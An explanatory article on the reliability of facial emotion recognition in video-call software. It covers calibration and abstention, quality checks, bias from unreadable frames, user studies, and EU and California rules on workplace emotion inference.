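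A low calibration error doesn't make a confidence score useful for deciding when to give no answer. If a recogniser is right on 70% of frames and reports 70% confidence for every frame, its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, but the scores can't be used to choose which labels to hide. A tester therefore also needs the area under the ROC curve, which here is the chance that a random correct label has a higher confidence score than a random wrong one, and would be 50% if the scores were guesses.

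### Scores adjusted on clear pictures

Calibration holds only for images like those used to fit it. After a distribution shift, such as from bright rooms to dark ones, accuracy can fall while confidence scores stay the same.

A vision-language model can be as confident in a wrong answer as in a right one. A developer can ask such a model to write down how sure it is, which researchers call stated or verbalised confidence. *Know What You do Not Know* (Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro, 2025) tested the stated confidence of GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus on photographs with noise, blur or compression added at five strengths, and collected more than 3,700 answers. In one case, GPT-4 Vision correctly reported a tag on a sheep's ear with 95% confidence. With some noise added, it reported nothing unusual, still with 95% confidence.

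On the easier questions, average confidence exceeded accuracy for every model and every kind of damage. On the harder ones, the gap widened as damage increased. GPT-4 Vision had the lowest calibration errors and, on the hard questions, refused to answer much more often than the other two models. Borszukovszki and colleagues think refusals probably helped, although they left refused questions out of the accuracy figures. The study used only 78 different questions, none about facial expressions, and all three models are now old.

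A test of newer, smaller models found the same weakness. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) tested Qwen2-VL on 100 photographs of food, each with four possible answers. The model was right 99% of the time on clean pictures and 22% of the time on severely darkened ones, about the same as guessing. Its average stated confidence fell only from 90% to 87%.

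Ferdous then fitted a temperature, which rescales the model's stated confidence, to the clean pictures, where that confidence had been slightly too low. The correction raised it from 90% to about 99% and cut the calibration error from 9 points to 0.2. On the darkest pictures, the same correction raised the stated confidence from 87% to about 98%, and the error grew from 65 points to 76. A developer who calibrates a call tool only on well-lit faces risks making it more overconfident on dark ones.

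The probability the network assigned to the words of its answer is a better signal than its stated confidence, if the developer has access to it. Under strong glare, this probability ranked correct answers above wrong ones 91% of the time, compared with 69% for stated confidence. Like stated confidence, it failed in severe darkness, where the figure was 62%. With 100 pictures, that is too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing.

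Larger models may do better. In a second study, *Bigger or Cheaper?*, Ferdous (2026) set each model's threshold so that it answered 90% of clean pictures, then kept that threshold for damaged ones. Under strong glare, a model with 2 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns) still answered 65% of the pictures and got 18% of those wrong. A model with 7 billion parameters answered only 44% and made no errors. This is how abstention should work, but 44 correct answers out of 44 are still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 7%.

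Training a model to state its confidence more accurately may not solve the problem. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) varied a model's written reasoning and measured how much its stated confidence in what it saw changed. The confidence hardly changed in about 64 to 73% of cases before calibration training and in 70 to 79% after it. For dark pictures, Ferdous advises checking the image before the model receives it.

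### Ambiguous faces and unfamiliar pictures

A recogniser's output can be uncertain for two reasons, which call for different responses. The expression may be ambiguous, so that people disagree about it too, or the picture may be unlike anything in the training data. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) calls abstaining in the first case ambiguity rejection and in the second novelty rejection. Statisticians call the two kinds of uncertainty aleatoric and epistemic.

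Suppose ten colleagues look at a clear picture of the man at the kitchen table, who is frowning slightly. Four choose "angry", four "confused" and two "neutral". A sharper picture wouldn't resolve their disagreement, so the recogniser should ideally give all three labels with the share for each. If his lamp then fails and the picture turns to noise, the recogniser's shares no longer describe his face, and it should give no label.

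Ordinary confidence scores are unreliable when an expression is ambiguous. In *Predicting Human Disagreement for Calibrated Dynamic Facial Expression Recognition*, Wang, Li and Wang (2026) tested four existing recognisers on DFEW, a collection of film clips with ten votes per clip. The scores were well calibrated where the voters agreed, but on the clips with the most disagreement the calibration error reached 28 points, mainly from overconfidence. Most training methods keep only the winning label, so they treat a 6–2–2 vote the same as a unanimous one.

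### An attempt to separate the two

In a June 2026 paper, *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, Inoshita and Ueno tried to measure the two kinds of uncertainty separately and act on each. They trained five copies of a large vision network on FERPlus, a collection of small greyscale faces with ten votes per picture and eight labels. The copies differed in their random starting conditions and the order of the training pictures. Together, they classified 85.7% of 3,563 test faces correctly.

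The method uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of shares is. For two labels, entropy runs from 0 bits when one label has the whole share to 1 bit when they split it 50–50. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the five networks' average answer. The part due to ambiguity is the average of the networks' separate entropies, and the rest is due to unfamiliarity.

To see why this works, suppose two networks each assign probabilities to two labels. If both give 50–50, the total entropy and the average of their separate entropies are both 1 bit. Unfamiliarity, the difference between them, is zero because both outputs show the same ambiguity. If one network gives 95–5 and the other 5–95, the average prediction is still 50–50 and the total is still 1 bit, but each network's own entropy is only 0.29 bits. The remaining 0.71 bits reflect disagreement between the networks, a sign that their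 training doesn't settle how to classify this picture.

Inoshita and Ueno found a correlation of .66 between the ambiguity measure and disagreement in the human votes. The unfamiliarity measure also correlated with disagreement, at .59, so the two measures do not clearly separate ambiguity from unfamiliarity. A single network trained on all the votes, instead of only the label with the most votes, matched human disagreement about as well as the ambiguity measure did, with a correlation of .67.

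To test the measure on unfamiliar pictures, they damaged images in eleven ways, including noise, blur, brightness changes, compression and a patch over the centre of the face, each at five strengths. At the greatest strength, averaged over five main kinds of damage, the measure ranked a damaged picture above a clean one 70% of the time, compared with 66% for one network's ordinary confidence. The new measure was clearly better for noise and pixelation, no better for brightness, and worse for covered faces. It could therefore easily miss problems caused by a bright window or a hand over the mouth.

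The unfamiliarity measure also failed to flag a change of dataset. The error rate doubled from 14% on FERPlus to about 29% on RAF-DB, whose images were converted to greyscale to match, yet the measure told the two datasets apart only 54% of the time. The paper calls this desirable because the shift is mild. Developers of call tools should be more concerned about a shift that doubles the errors without a warning, even if some of those errors come from different labelling conventions.

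In the final step, called routing, the method chose an action for each picture. It rejected the picture if unfamiliarity was high, reported the ambiguity if only ambiguity was high, and otherwise gave one label. With the threshold set to reject 70% of damaged pictures, the method kept 18% of the ambiguous clean faces, compared with 9.8% for a single confidence score. The paper presents this as a 1.8-fold improvement.

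However, the method rejected 82% of the ambiguous faces, while rejecting 70% of all pictures at random would have removed only 70% of them. It also rejected ambiguous faces at a higher rate than the damaged pictures it was supposed to catch. This may be partly because some pictures were so lightly damaged that the networks could still read them. Even so, every version scores below .50 on the paper's summary measure of routing, and random rejection would score .50.

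Inoshita and Ueno found that when the only goal was fewer wrong labels, one network's ordinary confidence did slightly better than the unfamiliarity measure and needed a fifth of the computation. The distinction between the two kinds of doubt is still useful for design, but measuring darkness or blur directly is probably a better way to find bad pictures than relying on disagreement between networks.

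Wang and colleagues use a similar approach. Their network learns from the full votes, and a separate score for picture quality is computed from eight measurements, including the detector's confidence, the distance between the eyes, sharpness, covered areas, yaw and pitch. The system combines these with two other signs of trouble: little evidence for any label, and different answers from different parts of a clip. It abstained on 41% of clips showing four kinds of emotion missing from its training data, and on 14% of clips showing emotions included in that data.

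### A series of checks

Video call software can run its checks one at a time, starting with those that need the least computation, and stop at the first one a frame fails. It should record which check failed, because a frame that is too dark needs a different remedy from a prediction with low confidence.

1. **Face found.** The detector has to find a face and keep following the same one. *FERGI* (2023), a study of facial reactions to computer-generated pictures, discarded frames with a detector confidence below 0.9, which usually meant that something covered the face.
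2. **Size.** The program measures the distance between the eyes in pixels before it enlarges the crop.
3. **Pose.** *FERGI* estimated yaw by dividing the distance from the left eye to the left edge of the face by the sum of that distance and its counterpart on the right. A frontal face gives about 0.5, and the study accepted 0.3 to 0.7. It used a similar ratio for pitch.
4. **Exposure and blur.** The program measures brightness and sharpness on the face alone. Tools for checking identity photos can supply the measurements, but not the limits.
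5. **Uncertainty.** If the picture passes but several labels remain plausible, the tool reports those labels or none. It shows a single label only when a calibrated score is high enough.
6. **Usable time.** The tool shows an average for a period only if it could read enough of that period.

Developers have to set the limits using labelled calls. For instance, they can sort test frames by the distance between the eyes and find the point below which errors rise sharply. A limit that works for a smile may be too loose for a lowered brow.

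Researchers have no agreed minimum for how much of a video must be usable. *A large-scale analysis of sex differences in facial expressions* kept webcam videos if the software found a face in at least 20% of frames, and still excluded 11.8% of the videos. A FaceReader study of children in hospital, *Effectiveness of Socially Assistive Robots in Promoting Positive Emotional Responses*, required 50%. *Predicting Trust Using Automated Assessment of Multivariate Interactional Synchrony* (2022) dropped a session if the tracker's confidence was low in more than 30% of either person's frames. *When Stillness Looks Fake* (2026), on detecting faked videos, treats results with less than 90% usable face crops as descriptive only, because the missing crops may bias the comparison.

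A minimum for the whole call can also hide a long gap. If the software reads 70% of an hour, the missing 18 minutes could be scattered blinks and nods, or an entire argument. Applying the minimum to each minute reveals such a gap.

### Fewer answers, fewer errors

When a tool can abstain, its coverage is the share of frames it answers, and its error on answered frames is the share of those answers that are wrong. Reporting that error without the coverage is as misleading as reporting accuracy on detected faces without the detection rate.

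The next table shows invented results for 1,000 frames at four confidence thresholds.

| Minimum confidence | Coverage | Wrong labels shown | Error on answered frames | Correct labels withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 300 | 30% | 0 |
| 60% | 80% | 176 | 22% | 76 |
| 80% | 50% | 75 | 15% | 275 |
| 90% | 20% | 20 | 10% | 520 |

The first 200 frames the tool withholds include 124 errors, so abstaining on them is worthwhile. The last 300 include only 55 errors, so withholding them also discards 245 correct labels. A host might accept that loss if a false "angry" could damage someone's reputation, but not if the tool just adds balloons when someone smiles.

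The system that Wang and colleagues built gives a real example of this curve. It was wrong on 28.2% of the film clips when it answered all of them, 22.9% when it answered the clearest 90%, and 19.4% when it answered the clearest 80%. Choosing the clips by ordinary confidence gave error rates of 24.5% and 21.5% at the same two levels, so the extra signals helped a little. Abstaining can't make a recogniser reliable if it does badly on most of the pictures it receives. On another collection, FERV39k, the system still got 40.8% of its answers wrong after declining to answer for a fifth of the clips.

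### The moments that go missing

People cover their faces, look down and move suddenly more in some emotional states than in others, so frames from those states fail the checks more often. Wang and colleagues' system abstained most often on disgust and fear, the two emotions on which human voters agreed least.

Quality checks can even remove a whole category of video. *Interpretable facial dynamics as behavioral and perceptual traces of deepfakes* (2026) excluded videos with poor face tracking, about 19% of the total. These included all 28 videos in the category "walk down hall angry", because such scenes typically began with the person far from the camera. An average of the remaining videos would have underestimated how much anger the full collection contained.

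On a call, suppose a man looks happy in 40 moments out of 100, neutral in 40 and upset in 20. The software can read 90% of the happy and neutral moments but only 40% of the upset ones, when he tends to rub his forehead and look away. It reads 36 happy, 36 neutral and 8 upset moments. Even if it labels every one correctly, it reports that he was upset 10% of the time, half the true figure. (These numbers are invented.)

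Discarding unreadable clips can remove some people from the results entirely. *Safeguarding Privacy* (2026), a study of attention in online learning, discarded clips in which the software lost the face for ten frames in a row or for more than thirty in total. This removed every clip of six people in one collection and twelve in another. A team average calculated this way leaves out the person who has the worst light or often leans on one hand, and it doesn't show that anyone is missing.

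Abstention can also make the remaining labels less accurate for some groups, even when it improves overall accuracy. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports that abstention widened accuracy gaps between groups across five collections of pictures and text, and that accuracy for some groups fell as the models abstained more. This happens when a group's wrong labels have high confidence scores. Suppose the software reads one woman's naturally low brows as anger in 40 frames out of 100, with 95% confidence, and labels the other 60 correctly with 70% confidence. If it gives no answer below 80% confidence, only the 40 wrong labels remain.

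*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) reports that uncertainty tends to be higher for groups with few examples in the training data, so people in those groups also get fewer answers. A tester should report coverage and error separately for each group and show the spread between individuals. The effects of dark or blurred pictures can be mistaken for demographic bias, as Microsoft found, and so can the effects of face size and pose, according to *Are Face Detection Models Biased?* (2022). People whose faces go unread get poor service whatever the cause until the problem is fixed, but knowing the cause helps a developer choose a fix.

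### An unread face is not a neutral one

A frame that the software could not read is not evidence that the person's face was neutral. It is easy to confuse a missing result with a neutral one when a program stores emotions as numbers, because a missing result often becomes a zero and zero often means no emotion.

Suppose the software takes one reading per second for ten minutes. The man at the kitchen table has poor light for half of that time, so 300 of the 600 readings fail. Of the 300 that succeed, 60 (20%) show a smile and the rest show a neutral face. If the software records the failures as neutral, his smile rate drops to 10%, and a colleague who smiled just as often in a well-lit office appears twice as cheerful.

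Repeating the last good reading makes a brief expression seem to last longer, as a frozen picture does. *Safeguarding Privacy* filled gaps this way only when they were shorter than ten frames, or a third of a second at 30 frames per second. Chang, Bodi and colleagues (2026), who recorded group conversations over Zoom for *VIP-MINGLE*, took the safer course of marking frames without a detected face as missing and leaving them unfilled. The interview reports in *Behavior quantification as the missing link between fields* (2023) also grey out periods in which the software found no face.

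Leaving out the failures is better than calling them neutral, but the resulting 20% is accurate only if he smiled as often in the unread half of the frames as in the rest. The software can show how far off that figure could be by calculating the two extremes. If he never smiled in the unread frames, the true share is 60 out of 600, or 10%. If he smiled in all of them, it is 360 out of 600, or 60%. With only 30 unread frames and the same 20% among the others, the range would be 19% to 24%, which is narrow enough for the average to be useful.

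## Designing a consumer video feature that will sometimes be wrong

Suppose a video-call tool alerts the host whenever someone looks confused. The numbers that follow are all invented. In an hour-long call with ten people, the tool takes one reading per person per minute, or 600 in all, and the person is confused in 30 of them. In good video, the tool catches 80% of the confused moments and raises a false alarm on 10% of the others. In poor video, it catches 60% and raises a false alarm on 20%.

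| | Good video | Poor video |
|---|---|---|
| Confused moments caught | 24 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| False alarms | 57 of 570 | 114 of 570 |
| Total alerts | 81 | 132 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 30% | 14% |
| Average time between alerts | 44 seconds | 27 seconds |

In good video, a vendor could truthfully advertise 89.5% accuracy, because the tool is right on 537 of the 600 readings. A tool that never raised an alert would be right on 95%. Confusion is rare, with 19 unconfused readings for every confused one, so the tool's 10% false-alarm rate produces more false alerts than correct ones. That rate would have to fall to about 4% for half of the alerts to be right, and to about 1% for four in five to be right.

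A host who gets an alert every 44 seconds will either start ignoring them or keep asking people whether they are lost when they are following well. On average, someone who is never confused sets off six alerts an hour in good video and 12 in poor video, so a person in a dim kitchen can look twice as confused as someone in good light. The false alarms may also cluster, and nearly all 57 could come from one man with naturally low eyebrows. Giving no reading for bad frames would remove some false alarms, but not those from a clear picture of someone thinking hard.

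### Asking people instead

A host who wants to know whether to explain something again could ask. *AffectiveSpotlight* (Murali, Hernandez and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier tool, Mudslide, that let students mark the confusing points in online lectures. Teachers found these marks more valuable and easier to interpret than feedback at the end. But buttons add work, and people who are absorbed or distracted forget to press them.

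*Exploring Changes in Communication* (Yang, 2023), a master's thesis from the University of Maryland, compared confusion detection with self-report in group calls. Yang split eight people into two teams, each with two native and two non-native English speakers, and each team held three Zoom meetings. The non-native speakers privately messaged the researcher one letter whenever they felt confused, and the native speakers reported when they thought a teammate was confused.

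After each meeting, OpenFace analysed the recordings. It counted a face as confused if the brow was lowered, the eyelids were tightened and the head was tilted more than 30 degrees. Two of the native speakers then reviewed charts that included these detections, while the other two reviewed charts without them.

On average across the results in the thesis, the software found 30% of the confused moments. The native speakers who never saw its detections found 54%, and those who saw them found 13%. Each group had only two people, so the difference doesn't show that the software made anyone worse at noticing confusion.

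The thesis also measured only recall and didn't count false alarms, so a program that flagged every second of the meeting would have scored 100%. The list of confused moments grew during the interviews, when participants reviewed moments that the software or a teammate had flagged and agreed that they had been confused. That probably raised the software's score.

One participant said he looks confused when he is silent and thinking. Participants also disagreed about whether searching for an English word counts as confusion, and using a better camera can't resolve that disagreement.

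Private messages may have been the most useful way to detect confusion in the study. Yang cites research in which non-native speakers avoided asking for clarification on video calls because they feared looking less competent. A discreet button would let them signal confusion without interrupting, but it would miss some cases, because some participants recognised their confusion only when they watched the recording. As a compromise, one native speaker suggested that the software detect possible confusion but let the person concerned decide whether to notify anyone.

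### A reading only the caller sees

Developers who still want to read faces take the least risk by showing each reading to the person it describes. In *FaceValue*, Park, Tang and Chevalier (2026) built a tool that adds comic-style marks to a caller's self-view that only the caller can see. An outline around the head changes colour according to how pleasant and how excited the expression seems. Lines appear when the caller nods, and a popping vein appears when the model is more than 80% confident that the face is angry. The software runs on the caller's own computer and displays no emotion words.

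Thirteen people, most of them students or researchers, each used the tool in five real meetings and filled in a diary after every one. Ten felt they looked at themselves more often, and eight found the detection predictable enough to use during a meeting. Eleven preferred the tool to an ordinary self-view or no self-view. But one participant said it tended to show negative emotion whenever they were thinking, another found the detection essentially random, and four reported more fatigue or mental effort.

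These are all self-reports. Park and colleagues did not measure how often the readings were right or whether anyone else in the meetings noticed a difference. One participant credited the tool when an interviewer called her lovely and brilliant, but the interviewer might have said the same without it.

The vague marks make errors hard to notice. One participant took a yellow outline to mean "neutral" and adjusted their expression to look more positive, but the software used yellow for expressions it scored as unpleasant and excited. The participant could have misread the colour, the software could have misclassified the expression, or both, and nothing in the self-view showed which had happened.

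A private cue can also affect other people on the call. In an example from the paper, a student, Taylor, frowns in confusion while a teammate presents a design. Taylor sees the popping vein and relaxes their face to avoid seeming annoyed. The presenter then misses a real sign that the design needs explaining. If the presenter also had a confusion alert, Taylor's relaxed face would keep it from going off.

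### A reading for the presenter

Presenters have a better reason than most to want emotion readings of other people. Murali and colleagues surveyed 175 employees of a large technology company, and 83% said they missed relevant feedback from the audience when presenting online. They most wanted to know about confusion and engagement.

The researchers then built a Microsoft Teams bot that scores each listener's face and head movements over 15 seconds and shows the presenter live video of the highest-scoring person. Nods and lowered brows, which the bot uses as a sign of confusion, add the most to the score, while sad and neutral faces add little.

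Fourteen presenters each gave three short talks to groups of about eight, one with the bot, one with a version that picked listeners at random and one with ordinary Teams. Their ratings of how easily they could see the audience's reactions were 5.9 out of 7 with the bot, 4.7 with the random version and 5.0 with ordinary Teams. With the bot, their ratings of how engaging they had been were also closer to the audience's.

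The random version makes this a better test than most because it separates the effect of choosing which face to show from the effect of enlarging one. But *AffectiveSpotlight* measured presenters' experience, not whether the people on screen were actually confused or engaged. The only accuracy figure for the brow detector is an F1 of .70 on a research dataset. The audience rated the talks about the same under all three conditions. Presenters spoke for 264 seconds on average with the bot, compared with 202 and 207 without it, but the statistical test reported for this difference would fit 21 presenters, not the study's 14.

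Conditions were also better than on most calls. In a pilot, varied backgrounds, lighting and camera angles had made the software less accurate, so the researchers asked participants to use a neutral background, suitable light and a frontal camera. A consumer product would have to work without those instructions. The participants all worked for the same company, and consumers may be less patient with technology.

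### A score kept by an employer

Some tools, such as MorphCast's Zoom app, save readings for later analysis, so it is possible to keep a score for each person. If an employer records the confusion alerts from one meeting a day for 220 working days, an employee who is never confused collects about 1,320 false alerts in good video and 2,640 in poor video. The second record is large because the tool keeps repeating the same error, but its size makes it look like strong evidence that the employee is slow.

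The presenter with a live alert can check it by looking at the listener's face or asking a question. A manager who reads a yearly score can't see the expressions it was based on, and the employee probably can't remember them months later. The table compares the three uses.

| | Private self-view cue | Alert to a presenter | Score kept by an employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can notice an error | The caller | The presenter, by looking or asking | Often nobody |
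| Likely cost of an error | A distraction or an unnecessary change of expression | An unnecessary question or explanation | A worse appraisal or a lost job |
| How long an error matters | Seconds | A minute or two | As long as the record exists |
| Main safeguard | Easy to ignore and switch off | Show the face and let the presenter judge | Don't keep the score |

A developer can tolerate more errors in the first column than in the second. No threshold makes the third column safe, because even a correctly read expression may not match what the employee felt, and the employer has no routine way to check.

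### The words on the screen

A tool can show a face, name a movement or name a feeling. Anyone can check "Ana's brow is lowered" by looking at Ana. "Ana is confused" adds a guess about her mind, so a tool that can only detect movements should report only the lowered brow.

The Teams bot avoids both sentences by showing only the listener's video. Presenters said this felt closer to presenting in person, and they could use what they knew about the person and the talk to interpret the expression. The software still influences presenters by choosing whom they see. They saw only 40% of the audience with the bot, compared with 87% with the random version. One listener complained that a presenter kept joking because one or two people found it funny.

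A symbol can label an emotion as definitely as a word. The *FaceValue* window never uses the word "anger", but anyone who reads comics will recognise its popping vein as anger. One participant expected to appear angry whenever they were confused. If a developer would be uncomfortable printing "angry" beside a caller's face, an angry icon needs the same scrutiny.

The wording should also distinguish "no reading" from "neutral" and leave out figures such as "87% confused", which a host could easily mistake for a measurement of how confused someone is.

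### One person or the group

Combining readings from several people can reduce false alerts. Suppose the tool from the first example alerts the host only when it labels at least three of the ten people as confused in the same minute. If each person's errors are independent, the tool still sends a false alert in about 7% of the minutes when nobody is confused, or roughly four times an hour, in good video. If a bad slide confuses six people at once, the tool alerts the host 99% of the time.

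However, if only one person is confused, the alert appears only about 19% of the time, so the group display usually misses the person who may need the most help. In poor video, false group alerts appear in about 32% of minutes, or 19 times an hour. Errors are also not fully independent. If a slide has tiny print, everyone may lean in and squint at once, and the software could label them all confused when they are only trying to read.

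A group display also protects privacy better. *CalmResponses* describes a system that shows speakers the audience's collective reactions. *Applied Emotion AI* (Bissinger, Herdin and Märtin) discusses a similar "barometer" that would let students in remote lectures report interest or confusion anonymously. A group display offers little anonymity in a three-person call, since the host can usually guess who frowned, so a developer could set a minimum group size and hide the display below it.

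### During the call or afterwards

A live alert lets a presenter explain something while people still care about it, but it also draws attention away from the conversation. Some presenters who used the Teams bot worried that an unexpected reaction might throw them off.

A summary after the call can show broader patterns without naming anyone. In the good-video example, an ordinary minute produces about one false alarm. A minute in which six of the ten people are confused produces about five alerts, so it stands out on a timeline. The host can replay that part of the recording and see whether the explanation was unclear.

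Replaying also helps people find errors, as it did for the Maryland participants. But the tool has to store data to produce a delayed summary, and a record made to improve a presentation could later be used in an appraisal. A safer design would keep only the group's timeline, delete it after a short period and prevent managers from exporting individual readings.

### Correcting a reading and switching it off

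People should be able to change the emotion labels a video feature gives them. *MindMirror* (Luo, Wang and Wang, 2026) describes a tool for computer workers that takes a picture when the user starts a check and then suggests an emotion label. The user can confirm, change or ignore the label before the tool saves anything. A language model then suggests what to do next, based on the confirmed label and the user's answers to three questions about their work.

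Six people tried the system for about 30 minutes each. They gave an average rating of 4.50 out of 5 to the statement that manual correction made it feel more controllable. The design that kept data on their own computer and required no account scored 4.67. These few users liked having control during a short trial, but their ratings don't measure whether people notice wrong labels or bother to correct them in daily use.

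The paper also reports 94.49% accuracy, measured on 6,767 benchmark pictures rather than on the six users. Luo and colleagues had removed severely blurred, low-resolution and partly covered faces, and pictures with inconsistent labels, which excluded many of the pictures a call tool would struggle with. They could have estimated accuracy in use by counting how often people changed the suggested label, though some people would accept a wrong suggestion because it was already there.

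To reduce that influence, a tool could sometimes ask how the user feels before showing its own label. The developer would then have two independent answers to compare. Those answers are sensitive, so the tool should keep them on the device unless the user agrees to share them.

Switching the feature off has to be as easy as muting a microphone. After small studies in which the software, observers and participants sometimes disagreed, Bissinger and colleagues proposed an interface that lets people approve, reject or stop the analysis. On a group call, the host should see the same blank state whether someone has opted out or the software can't read their face, so that the host can't draw conclusions from the choice to opt out.

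The host shouldn't be able to consent for everyone. *AffectiveSpotlight* recommends requiring the presenter to turn the feature on and the audience to accept it, as with recording. It also recommends making sure the audience knows what information the presenter receives. Even then, employees may not have a free choice, because a worker whose manager switches on emotion analysis at the start of a meeting may click "accept" to avoid an awkward conversation.

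### The case for using such tools

Video calls hide useful signals. A presenter looking at slides may see only a few small faces, and *CalmResponses* cites research in which speakers felt anxious and stressed when they received no non-verbal signals from their audience. According to *Exploring the Effects of Audience Visibility on Presenters and Attendees*, presenters find webcams useful for seeing their audience and encouraging attention, but not all attendees benefit. A tool that points out someone who looks puzzled could help even if it is often wrong, provided the presenter treats it only as a reason to look at that person.

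It could also help people who are reluctant to interrupt. One non-native speaker in the Maryland study said he would like software to notify native speakers when he was confused, if it could do so accurately, but the software in the study could not.

Without emotion recognition, some disabled users would have no access to the expression at all. A blind person may want to know that a friend is smiling, and Microsoft kept emotion recognition available for accessibility products such as Seeing AI. Bissinger and colleagues describe wearable cameras and glasses that could help autistic people recognise expressions. These uses are easier to justify than a manager's dashboard, but the people who most need the labels may be least able to notice when one is wrong, whereas a sighted presenter can check the face. Describing the smile without naming a feeling would reduce the risk of misleading them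 and still be useful.

### The case against

The most immediate danger is that people trust the label too much. Participants in the Melbourne video-call study could see the software's labels, and their own answers usually matched them. The two Maryland participants who saw the software's detections next to their teammates' own reports could see the errors, and they became sceptical of the detections. A host with an ordinary dashboard sees the software's labels without any self-reports to compare them with.

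People may also start performing for the camera. One *FaceValue* user nodded more after the lines around their face showed that the software had detected a nod. That was harmless, and perhaps friendly, but if a manager received an engagement score, employees would learn to nod and smile at regular intervals. Their scores could then rise while their attention fell, because keeping up an attentive face takes effort that could have gone into listening.

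This burden would not fall equally on everyone. Park and colleagues warn that feedback based on typical expressions could push autistic and other neurodivergent people to mask their natural ones. They also say people might become dependent on the feedback and feel unable to attend a meeting without it. The small trial can't show how common either problem would be, but both are reasons to avoid making the feedback compulsory or permanent.

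Surveillance is another concern. Some participants in the Teams study preferred not to contribute readings because they might be multitasking or because they found video analysis invasive. In California, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1883* (2026) argued that nobody should have to trade their privacy for a job. Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center told Merchant (2026), in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, that employers' use of electronic monitoring had been a "wild west" without rules. Better accuracy would not answer this objection, because a perfect emotion detector would give an employer even more information that employees may want to keep private.

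The user studies support further trials of private cues and of tools that help presenters notice a face. None of them tested an employer score, and their results give no reason to think one would be fair.

### The rules in the European Union

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act has prohibited selling or using AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines from the same month give reading emotions from hybrid work teams' video calls as an example of a prohibited use, even when the purpose is to improve team dynamics.

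The Act's preamble explains the ban partly by the technology's unreliability. It notes that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and that even one person does not always express an emotion the same way. It lists the main shortcomings as limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability. It also cites the imbalance of power at work and in education, which would remain even if the software improved.

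Whether a feature names movements or feelings can affect whether it counts as emotion recognition under the EU AI Act. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, which includes data about a face. The preamble excludes the mere detection of an obvious expression, such as a smile or frown, unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. A tool that reports "happy" therefore falls within the definition, but one that reports "smiling" may not. Changing the label from "unhappy" to "frowning" doesn't take a tool outside the definition if the vendor still sells the result as a measure of team morale.

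Article 5 has no general exception for readings that only the employee sees. A developer who wants to offer a private emotion cue for work calls in the EU therefore needs legal advice, even if the employer never receives the data.

Outside workplaces and education, the Act classifies emotion recognition as high-risk, which brings further duties for developers and professional users. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, so sellers should check the current version of the Act for the dates that apply. The proposal did not remove the ban on emotion inference at work and in education.

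Article 50 separately requires organisations that use emotion recognition to inform the people exposed to it, from 2 August 2026 in the Act as originally adopted. The duty applies to "deployers", a term that excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional activities. A company that analyses customers' faces during sales calls has to tell them. Someone who uses a consumer app on a call with a friend generally has no such duty under the Act, but a well-designed app would still notify the friend. Privacy law may still apply to the company behind the app.

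### California's new law

California's governor signed a narrower ban, AB 1883, on 30 September 2026, as Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports. The enacted text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026), bars employers from using AI-based workplace surveillance tools to recognise, infer or predict an employee's emotional state, or to collect data from an employee's nervous system.

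The law's definition of a surveillance tool includes video systems that collect data about employees' behaviour, and the law covers both public and private employers. An employer's emotion dashboard for staff meetings appears to be banned. The law doesn't prohibit workplace surveillance in general, as Barnes & Thornburg's *California Passes AB 1883 Targeting AI Workplace Surveillance* points out, so an employer could still record meetings or track working time if other laws allow it.

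Some aviation, defence, space and national security work is exempt where federal requirements make the surveillance reasonably necessary. Under another clause, the section does not prohibit employers from using surveillance tools "to ensure safety". It is unclear from the wording how far an employer could rely on this clause to justify emotion recognition. A fatigue alarm for a lorry driver is much more clearly connected to safety than a stress score for office workers.

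Violations carry a penalty of up to $500 each. The Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor can enforce the law and ask a court to stop the practice. An earlier draft would have let employees file their own civil suits. The text doesn't specify whether each meeting, employee or reading counts as a separate violation, so the total penalty for an employer that monitors hundreds of calls could vary widely.

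AB 1883 sets no start date. *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* explains that California laws generally take effect on 1 January of the following year unless they specify otherwise, so AB 1883 should take effect on 1 January 2027. The ban applies to employers' use of these tools on employees. It does not cover a student in a class or a friend on a private call, so a consumer feature could be legal in California and still raise a false alarm about once a minute.
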